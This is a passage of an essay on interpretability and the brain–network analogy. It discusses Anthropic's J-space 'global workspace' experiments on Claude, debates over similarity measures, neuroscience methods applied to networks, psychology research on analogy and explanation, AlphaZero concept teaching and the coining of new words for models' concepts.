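In October 2025 Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. To match the length of earlier lines, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens of varying length. The team found features that are active one after another as the line grows, each over a limited range of positions, and compared them to place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular place.

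The features resemble place cells in that both indicate a position through a set of overlapping ranges. But most of the explanation concerns what the model does with the count. The activations for successive counts lie along a curve in a space of few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width and estimate how much room remains. The team supported this account with interventions, and also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count. None of this depends on how place cells work. If we called the features "position features" instead, we would lose only a quick way of describing them to people who know some neuroscience.

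Place cells could still suggest an experiment. When a rat moves to a different room, its place cells often switch to new locations unrelated to the old ones. A researcher could check whether Claude's features rearrange similarly when the text changes from prose to computer code. If they don't, that difference is part of the negative analogy, and the name "place cell" would mislead the readers who know most about place cells.

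### A global workspace in Claude

Your brain adjusts your posture as you read without your noticing, but you can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses examples like these to introduce an ambitious comparison between language models and brains. Global workspace theory tries to explain the difference by proposing that the brain contains many specialised processors, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, from which many other processes can read it. The workspace can hold very little, so information competes to enter it. In the version that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed, entry involves "ignition", a late and sudden amplification of one interpretation at the expense of others.

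The theory in this form concerns which information a person can use. Whether it also explains what experience feels like is a separate and much disputed question. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of internal representations with the functions of a workspace, but they take no position on whether the theory explains experience.

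They found these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which looks for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction measures how much a slight change in each number of the earlier vector changes each number of the final layer's vector, for the same token or a later one $t'$. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects peculiar to any one text. The model's usual output step then converts the result into a ranked list of words. A vector belongs to the J-space if it is the sum of a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

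### What the swaps showed

A method that looks for words a model might produce is bound to find representations connected with verbal output. Gurnee and colleagues tested for five functions of a workspace, and it was much less certain that the same representations would have the others.

Their results on report already went beyond what the method guaranteed. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens, and swapping its direction for that of "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". They also divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

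Next they tested whether the model could control what the J-space contained. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-lens halfway through the word "crookedly". A concept appeared less often when they told the model to ignore it than when they told the model to focus on it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. People have the same difficulty when told not to think of a white bear.

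The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts like this, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

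According to the theory, many different processes can use whatever is in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied one swap, replacing France with China, to several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across a wider range of subjects, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in a form that the J-lens misses.

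Finally, the workspace should be unnecessary for routine processing. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They found the same division in the line-breaking task. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while the model was deciding where to break a line, and changing numbers in the J-space had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

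They also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active word directions at each token over a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on mathematical word problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it had less to keep in its activations.

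### Where the comparison stops

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has everything the theory finds in brains.

| Feature of the theory | Evidence in Claude |
| --- | --- |
| many processes can read the workspace | J-space directions connect to unusually many later components |
| limited capacity | about 25 word directions active at once, with no more than 10% of the variance |
| ignition | a sharp switch between two interpretations, though perhaps not for the same reason |
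| broadcast through feedback loops | broadcast only from earlier to later layers within a single pass |
| separate, specialised processors | none shown |

The test for ignition used input vectors that blended two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This measurement did not use the J-lens, so the lens cannot have produced the jump. But a network that has to settle on one answer may well develop a threshold somewhere even if it has no workspace.

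The estimate of capacity is also uncertain. In *No Space Like J-Space*, thezvi reports Dehaene's point that 25 active directions may amount to only about six distinct concepts. Several of the directions may reflect a single concept. In the original study, for example, the J-lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the model had read the single word "shark".

The last of the five functions has a deeper problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. The test would be stronger if researchers classified the tasks beforehand, for instance by whether people can do them while distracted.

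The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the whole approach. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he calls J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and says that experiments on language models are very hard to control. He also doubts that the work will ever go through peer review. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong a criticism of the functional claims, because the experiments could have contradicted them. Swapping "spider" for "ant" could have left the answer at 8, and the part of a representation outside the J-space could have worked just as well as the part inside. Hoel's objection is stronger against treating the J-space as a measure of consciousness, because the method selects representations by their effect on words and so cannot find anything that Claude can use but has no word for. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens captures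 the workspace only approximately, and that many concepts take more than one token to express.

One of their own results is also a reason not to treat the J-space as evidence of experience. Suppressing part of the J-space made Claude describe itself in flatter, more mechanical language, and it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of people, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. *J-Space*, an independent explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work settles nothing about subjective experience.

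Anthropic asked outside experts to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion in May and June 2026, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. They know what global workspace theory requires better than almost anyone, but they are not neutral about it because they helped develop it.

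We could describe every result of the swaps without the word "workspace", by saying that Claude has a small set of word-linked directions, that later layers use them to answer questions and to reason in several steps, and that Claude can write fluent text without them. The brain theory seems to have mattered more for discovering these results than for describing them. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the model of Dehaene, Naccache and Changeux inspired much of the research, and without it the team might not have looked for ignition or tested routine tasks separately.

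A defender of the term can reply that "workspace" is a literal classification, like "pump" for the heart. On this view, any system has a workspace if it makes a small selection of its information available to many processes. This definition is reasonable and Claude meets it at least in part, but it does not involve brains. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed the theory in the 1980s, had borrowed the idea from computer science, where programs called blackboard systems let specialised routines share results in a common memory.

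### Measuring the likeness

Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain have mostly studied the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. The early layers of image networks most closely resemble the early areas of the stream, and later layers most closely resemble later areas. This was surprising because researchers had not trained the networks on brain data. The significance of the resemblance depends on how researchers measure it.

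A common method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then calculate how much each one's responses differ between the two pictures in every pair. The animal and the network count as similar if the same pairs produce similar responses in both. But there are several ways to compare two responses. For example, three neurons might respond to an orange with activities (1, 2, 3), to a lemon with (2, 4, 6) and to a tennis ball with (3, 2, 1).

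| Pair | Correlation | Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| orange and lemon | 1 | 3.7 |
| orange and tennis ball | −1 | 2.8 |

The orange is most similar to the lemon by correlation, because the responses to the two fruits have the same pattern and differ only in strength, but it is closer to the tennis ball by distance. The right measure depends on whether the rest of the brain responds to the pattern alone or also to its strength.

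Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that these measures pick out different mechanisms, and that nobody has established which of them matters for recognising objects. A high score therefore does not show that a network recognises objects as a brain does. She also denies that current networks describe even a possible mechanism, because they are so idealised and their designers put so little theory into them.

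The other common method predicts each real neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the network's units. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, point out that this sum is a "synthetic neuron", and that the information in it may play no part in how the network recognises anything. Researchers who match networks to algorithms face the same difficulty, as Sutter and colleagues showed with their flexible maps.

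Cao and Yamins defend the networks as models of the brain. They start from an existing requirement that a mechanistic model's variables should correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and that the dependencies among the variables should correspond to causal relations among those parts. They add that a model must be "runnable", meaning detailed enough to produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also propose matching models to brains by the principles neuroscientists already use to match one animal's brain to another's. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so it would be unfair to demand an exact match from a network.

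This is a good reply to anyone who expects neurons to correspond one to one, but a less persuasive reason to accept the same statistical match as evidence of a shared mechanism. Two monkeys share ancestry and anatomy, so we have grounds to think their brains work alike before we compare any recordings. We have much weaker grounds to think this of a monkey and a network.

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, consider the question in their title badly posed and do not take sides. They ask researchers to define explanation, specify what they want to explain, and say which features of the model they attribute to the brain. A researcher might claim, for example, that the ventral stream has the same order of stages as a network, but not that it learns the same way. They also ask how much of an explanation a model provides and who has to be able to understand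 it. Answering these questions removes some of the disagreement, because Cao and Yamins can be right that a network captures part of how the brain processes images, and Grujičić can also be right that we cannot tell from a similarity score which part.

Similarity scores had seemed to support the view that successive layers of a network match successive visual areas of the brain. Colaço and colleagues describe a test of this view by Sexton and Love, who replaced one layer's activity with recorded brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas worked only when they fed it into a late layer, which counts against the view.

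Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo intervened in the other direction, using a network to design artificial images for particular sites in V4, an intermediate visual area in macaques. According to Grujičić and Illari, some of these images raised activity at the sites above the highest level that natural images normally produced. A superficial likeness between network and brain would be unlikely to allow such control. Grujičić and Illari nevertheless conclude that the two intervention studies have improved prediction and control but do not yet explain object recognition, because the studies lead to conflicting conclusions about which parts carry out which operations.

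Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which Kästner and Crook cite, gives a reason to expect real similarities between networks and brains. It implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. If a problem has few solutions, evolution and training may both arrive at the same one.

Grid cells seemed to be an example. These neurons fire when an animal is at any of many points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several teams reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop similar units. For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 such networks. Most learned the task, but few developed grid cells. The pattern appeared only with particular encodings of position in the training targets, and those encodings also fixed the spacing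 of the grid. The earlier researchers had therefore built much of the likeness into the training. Cao and Yamins could answer that tracking a position is too easy to force one solution. If so, we need to know how hard a task is before we treat a likeness as evidence of a common mechanism.

### Borrowing the methods of neuroscience

Researchers can also study networks with the methods of neuroscience, whether or not networks resemble brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a system that people understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and treated each game as a behaviour of an organism.

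Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor, much as a neuroscientist studies the effects of damage to a small part of a brain, and checked whether each of three video games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, which could suggest that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although no transistor functions to represent brightness. When they searched for patterns across all the transistors, they recovered the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. But these methods did not reveal the hierarchy of registers, adders and instructions by which the chip processes information.

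Removing transistors was misleading because a transistor is a small part of a device such as an adder, which any program may use. The games differ in their programs, which are not stored in the processor. Language models raise a similar difficulty, since much of what a model does depends on its prompt. An attention head that matters only for questions about capital cities may be doing something general that the other test questions happened not to need.

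The study does not discredit every neuroscience method. Jonas and Kording mostly looked for structure in their data without first guessing how the chip worked. Someone who suspected that it contained an adder could have set the adder's inputs and checked its output. A researcher with such a definite hypothesis can learn much more from the same access to the chip.

Kästner and Crook's defence of methods from the life sciences depends on this difference. They argue that once AI systems are complex enough, we should investigate them as we do living things. Biologists divide a system's behaviour into simpler functions, assign each function to a part, and test the result by putting the parts back together. They say networks and organisms call for similar research strategies, though the individual techniques may differ. Their main example of all three steps is the hand-built curve detector. They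 also discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which explained why it mistook an apple for a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it.

Kästner and Crook answer several objections. If networks contain structures we have no concepts for, researchers can invent new concepts, as biologists often have. If functions do not belong to single neurons, researchers can look for groups or directions instead. Critics also say that biology is a poor guide because its methods have not yet explained the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier to study, since researchers know every weight, can perform any experiment they like, and can build networks that are simpler to analyse.

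These advantages help, but Jonas and Kording's methods failed even though they knew every connection in their chip and could intervene wherever they liked. The curve-detector team succeeded because, in addition to access, they had a definite account of what each part did and tested it by building a copy.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) shows that interpretability researchers have repeated mistakes that neuroscientists had learned to avoid.

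| Tempting inference | Problem in brains | Problem in networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| these neurons respond to a property, so they are where the system represents it | information about a task remains in prefrontal cortex even when the analysis leaves out the neurons that respond to it individually | how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to its importance |
| we can read information from the activity, so the system uses it | many visual areas carry information about an object's category, but only some predict how people classify it | models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require |
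| damage to a part stops a behaviour, so that part produces it | silencing a song area stops a zebra finch singing at once, yet after permanent damage the bird recovers | when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss |

The finch's recovery suggests that suddenly silencing the area had disturbed other circuits, which could work without it once they had time to adjust. If researchers had only silenced the area briefly, they would have had good reason to make the last inference and conclude that the area was necessary for song.

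Even when researchers know what each part does, they may not know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe mice that have to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who silenced only one side might conclude that the area had nothing to do with the plan.

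Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into principles for interpretability. Researchers should treat the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis, and check that the network uses any information they can read from it. They should then work out what each part does, how the parts fit together, and which of these findings hold for other networks. At every stage, they should ask how much each result depends on how they measured it.

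These principles can be justified without reference to the brain. A statistician could have worked out that reading a signal from a system does not prove that the system uses it. But neuroscientists took decades to move from studying single cells that seemed to recognise faces to studying the joint activity of whole populations of cells, and researchers on image networks then followed nearly the same path. Those researchers could have saved time by treating the history of neuroscience as a warning, even if networks and brains had no mechanism in common.

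### Simplification or shared computation

Even if a network and the ventral stream matched on every measure we have, we could understand the match in two ways. On the literal view, both systems carry out some of the same computations in different materials, and researchers can discover which. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta rejects this view in *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*. She holds that a brain is like a computer in certain respects, which depend partly on what scientists want to know and on the techniques they use. On her view, scientists construct the ideal pattern that fits both systems.

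Chirimuuta thinks the comparison helps scientists by letting them simplify. A brain cell does many things, most of which keep it alive. By thinking of the brain as a computer, neuroscientists can separate what processes information from "mere metabolic support" and ignore nearly everything else. She borrows much from Hesse, who thought that an analogy rests on properties that source and target really share. Unlike Hesse, Chirimuuta does not assume that brains and computers share any properties apart from our interest in them.

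Chirimuuta claims only that the brain is usefully like a computer, so she does not have to explain what it is for a physical system to run an algorithm. Anyone who says that a brain literally runs one does need such an explanation, and Putnam's rock example shows how easily it can count too many systems as running algorithms. Chirimuuta also recommends paying more attention to the differences between brains and computers, because the details that the comparison leaves out may be the ones that matter for capacities it has trouble explaining, such as consciousness.

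A defender of the literal view can point to the artificial images that drove V4 neurons beyond their usual maximum. If the likeness between networks and brains depended so much on our interests, it would be odd that it let researchers control a monkey's neurons. Chirimuuta can answer that a model may predict well without sharing a mechanism with its target, as the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues seems to have done. But control is harder than prediction, so the images remain the best evidence for the literal view.

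Chirimuuta's argument about brains is weaker for networks. A network has no metabolism to set aside, and we can state exactly what it computes by listing its weights. Researchers have to simplify only when they want a shorter description. When Gurnee and colleagues describe Claude's reasoning in terms of the J-space, they leave out most of the model's activations, much as a neuroscientist leaves out most of what a cell does.

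Researchers can test whether what they left out of an explanation matters. In one experiment with 90 two-step questions, they swapped only the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space, and this changed the answer in 28% of cases. When they also held the concept's J-space activity fixed, the swap changed the answer in only 6%. For these questions, then, the rest of the representation affected the answer mostly through the J-space. This gives the researchers a reason to ignore the rest that does not depend on their interests. Nobody can run the same test on a person, because it would require replacing one thought with another while holding everything else in the brain fixed. A literal claim about how Claude reasons can therefore have better support than the claim that people reason in the same way.

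## Whether people can understand a network without a familiar comparison

Long before language models existed, psychologists were testing whether comparisons help people understand things. They mostly used puzzles and school physics, so their results are only indirect evidence about how people understand neural networks. But they measured what people can do with a comparison, which nobody can establish by argument alone.

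### The general and the doctor

In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they reach full strength only where they meet.

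Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines under every road will explode if a large force passes over them, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them along different roads at the same time.

About one student in ten solved the puzzle without the story. Among students who had just read the story, about three quarters or more solved it when given a hint that the story might help, but only 20 to 30% did without the hint. The comparison helped most students once somebody pointed it out, though a few did not need it.

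The puzzle tests whether people can invent a solution, which is harder than understanding one. Almost anyone can follow the idea of converging rays once they hear it, with or without the story of the general. The result therefore applies more to researchers looking for a network's mechanism than to readers of a finished explanation.

Researchers may fail to think of the right comparison. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study in which people had to argue for a course of action by comparing it with the plot of a popular film they had seen. Seventy percent used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when the two shared just an underlying pattern. Experts are better at finding such comparisons in their own field, perhaps because they have learned its technical terms. Someone who knows Fourier analysis well may therefore recognise a circle in a list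 of activations without thinking of a clock.

### Water and crowds

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes how people use a comparison once they have it. They match each item in the source to one item in the target by its role, so the general's soldiers correspond to the rays even though the two look nothing alike. They prefer to carry over relations that belong together, such as a cause and its effect. If the source has something the target seems to lack, they infer that the target has it too.

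If people reason like this, two comparisons for the same thing should help them answer different questions. In 1983 Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner tested this prediction with simple electric circuits. Beginners often make mistakes when a circuit gains a second battery or resistor (a component that limits the current).

| Change to a circuit with one battery and one resistor | Total current |
| --- | --- |
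| add a battery in line with the first | doubles |
| add a battery side by side with the first | stays the same |
| add a resistor in line with the first | halves |
| add a resistor side by side with the first | doubles |

Someone who thinks of electricity as flowing water can treat a battery as a raised tank. Stacking two tanks doubles the pressure at the bottom, while putting them side by side leaves it unchanged, so this picture leads to the right answers about batteries. It helps less with resistors, because people tend to imagine that any extra obstacle reduces the flow.

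Someone who pictures electric current as a moving crowd can treat each resistor as a gate. Two gates in a row hold people up, but two side by side let through twice as many people as one gate would. Reasoning this way leads to the right answers about resistors, but nothing in a crowd obviously corresponds to a battery.

In a study by Gentner and Gentner, students who already thought of electricity as flowing water did better on battery problems, and those who thought of it as a moving crowd did better on resistor problems. The groups were small, and the students had chosen their own comparisons, so they may have differed in other ways. Gentner and Gentner then taught the comparisons to new students. The crowd comparison again helped with resistors. The water comparison did not clearly help with batteries, apparently because many students did not know how tanks of water behave, and even a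 correct comparison can be useless to someone who does not understand its source.

The same should be true of networks. Comparing a network to a clock helps us predict what happens when a researcher changes one of the network's angles, but it doesn't help us predict which pairs of numbers a pizza network handles badly.

People can also stop needing a comparison. Gentner reports that comparing two cases makes their shared structure easier to notice, and that people may remember this structure as a general pattern, especially if it has a name. For example, middle-school students learned algebra better when they explicitly compared worked examples. Someone who has learned the general pattern may no longer need either case, which fits Hempel's view that analogies help people grasp explanations but aren't part of them.

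### Feeling sure and being able to explain

Readers often think they understand a mechanism when they do not. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for facts, such as countries' capitals, and for procedures, such as how to make a dish.

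Other researchers have repeatedly found that people lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something, including government policies. A 2013 study reported that people also become more moderate about a policy after trying to explain it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated that study three times, people again lowered their ratings, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

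A comparison could easily produce the same illusion. We use clocks every day, so "it adds like a clock" may feel like a complete explanation to someone who cannot say what the network does with its angles.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that irrelevant information can also make an explanation more satisfying. They described 18 psychological findings, each with a good or a circular explanation. One finding was that people overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The circular explanation was essentially that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans had shown activity in the frontal lobes, which explained nothing further. This addition made the circular explanations much more satisfying to people without training in neuroscience and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts.

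Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin pooled many of them in a 2024 review and found that the effect was real. Other researchers have found that people also prefer explanations of biology that mention irrelevant chemistry, so the effect isn't limited to neuroscience. All these experiments used explanations of people or nature. It is reasonable to expect that phrases such as "place cell" and "global workspace" also make explanations of networks more convincing, but someone would have to test that directly.

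Because of results like these, de Regt's distinction between a feeling of understanding and the skill of using a theory matters in practice. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation works should test what its readers can do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests asking a person to predict how a machine will classify examples she has not seen. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) adds a comparison group. If $\tau_h$ is the average score of people who studied only examples and $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score of people who studied a machine's explanation, the explanation's effect is

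$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h.$$

The effect must be above zero before anyone can claim that people have learned something from the machine. According to the paper's subtitle, explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, in which a learner chooses which examples to ask about.

To find out whether the clock is essential, we would instead compare the scores of people who studied only the sines and cosines with the scores of those who studied the clock. If the groups scored equally, readers like these would not need the clock. If only the clock group did better than chance, these readers would need the clock or something like it.

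### Parrots, JPEGs and minds

People who use language models already have comparisons for them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites nationally representative studies that found the public's metaphors for AI follow regular patterns, help predict whether people trust and adopt it, and have become more human-like over time. It also cites studies that found users confuse generating text with searching for it, and judge a system's accuracy and risks differently when its interface seems more human.

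Lin is most interested in comparisons that began with a limited purpose. The phrase "stochastic parrots" came from a critique of the size of language models, the origins of their training data and the harms of human-like text. The claim that models join words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" compared training to image compression that discards detail to save space. Lin argues that people who repeat such phrases without their original context turn them into folk theories, or informal beliefs about what these systems are and could ever do.

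| Folk theory | What is right about it | What it wrongly leads people to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a parrot, or autocomplete | training teaches the base model to predict the next token | a product built on the model can do nothing more, even with tools |
| the average of the internet | training teaches the model how likely many different continuations are | bland writing is unavoidable, whatever the prompt and settings |
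| a store of copied text | models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | every output is a copy |
| a human-like mind | models perform many tasks competently | they have beliefs, desires or rights |

These are failures to keep track of the negative analogy, the ways in which the two things differ. Comparing a model to a parrot is reasonable as long as the speaker says how the two are alike. Once she stops, her listeners assume other similarities based on what they know about parrots.

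Lin presents examples and arguments but no experiment that traces a phrase from its origin to a reader's beliefs, so we don't know how often this happens. Some people may already have believed that models only copy text when they heard the parrot phrase, and adopted it because it fitted. The paper proposes treating language models as "simulators of discourse and task performance", which is another comparison, but one that comes with definitions. For instance, Lin distinguishes what a model stores in its weights from what is in its current prompt and from what a product saves in a separate database. A reader who knows these differences can use the word "memory" without being misled.

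Readers may supply their own comparison when an explanation leaves one out. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review evidence that people readily use themselves as a model for whatever they do not understand. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Language strengthens this tendency, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. Freire and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program.

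If people habitually compare unfamiliar things to familiar ones, readers who are given no comparison for a language model may keep the one they started with, which is often to a person. That is a good practical reason to offer a better comparison and say where it fails. But it doesn't show that people cannot understand a network without one, since people who habitually make comparisons may still be able to do without them.

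### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The strongest evidence would come from people who learned something from a network that nobody had a name for or a comparison to explain. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people such things from AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself.

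They assumed that a concept is a direction $v$ in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for each position they compared a continuation it preferred with a worse one it had considered. They then looked for the simplest direction that ranked the preferred one at least as high after every move:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

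Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and the worse one, respectively. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, tends to make most of the entries zero.

This gave them many candidate concepts. They first kept only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6%. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns found in human games could describe those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

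Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's chosen moves and some of its calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of positions:

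| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Every player improved, but the fourth solved only one more position than before, and the new positions may have been easier. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its patience, rather than any particular concept. When Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked for this by also training it on unrelated positions, which helped it much less. The grandmaster experiment had no such comparison. But the players may have learned more than their scores show, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

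*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites this experiment as proof that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". The results are encouraging, but four players and 11 extra correct answers are too few to prove that the concepts were learnable. The players' comments also show that "alien" is too strong a word.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked a black pawn into advancing, and then moved it to the good one. The advanced pawn weakened the black king's defences, and in one continuation this allowed White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained that the pawn would also serve as a "hook" for an attack. The grandmaster had found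 none of the four moves for that concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Provoking a pawn, attacking a king and giving up a queen are all familiar ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues also measured how the new concepts were related to ones people had already labelled, and found that this one was strongly connected to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They conclude that AlphaZero often combines known concepts in ways that go against human principles. The players seem to have gained new knowledge of when to give familiar ideas more or less weight, without learning a new vocabulary.

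Another concept involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position from the first test but missed it in one from the last. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had not learned the concept, and suggested that more examples might have helped.

The examples therefore reintroduced familiar concepts, but nobody explained AlphaZero to the players by comparing it to a familiar mechanism. The players compared chess positions and looked for what they had in common, which Gentner would also call analogy. Analogy may well be essential to learning such concepts if comparing examples counts. But the experiment suggests that experts can learn them without a comparison to something like a clock, though they needed years of chess experience to do so.

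### Inventing words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that researchers should invent words for what they find in networks because a familiar name encourages us to assume that the thing is familiar. This is nearly the opposite of the usual argument for analogy. For example, OpenAI used the name "sentiment neuron" for a neuron whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text. A new word would have reminded researchers that what the neuron responds to probably differs from what we mean by sentiment.

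They accept that we could describe any machine concept in existing words, but the description might take a paragraph every time. A single word is also easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". Chess players already have many such words, such as "fork" for an attack on two pieces at once. A player can use the word without thinking about cutlery. Many new words start as comparisons like this, but people soon stop needing the comparison to understand them.

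To test the idea, Hewitt and colleagues added a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only that word's vector. One such word was meant to make answers more varied. When they asked an ordinary version of Google's Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of naming the right number within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

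The researchers trained another word on answers that Gemma had rated highly, so that the word would mean a good answer by Gemma's standards. When asked for an extremely good answer in this sense, Gemma produced effusive writing, which it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for the opposite, it produced answers that it rated 3.2, some of which were refusals to help. One could infer that Gemma tends to rate rich language higher and refusals lower, but that inference still relies on two ordinary concepts.

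Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained seven new words for a model, each on examples of one kind of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On average, using a word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word with the model's description. The descriptions moved the model 83% of the way.

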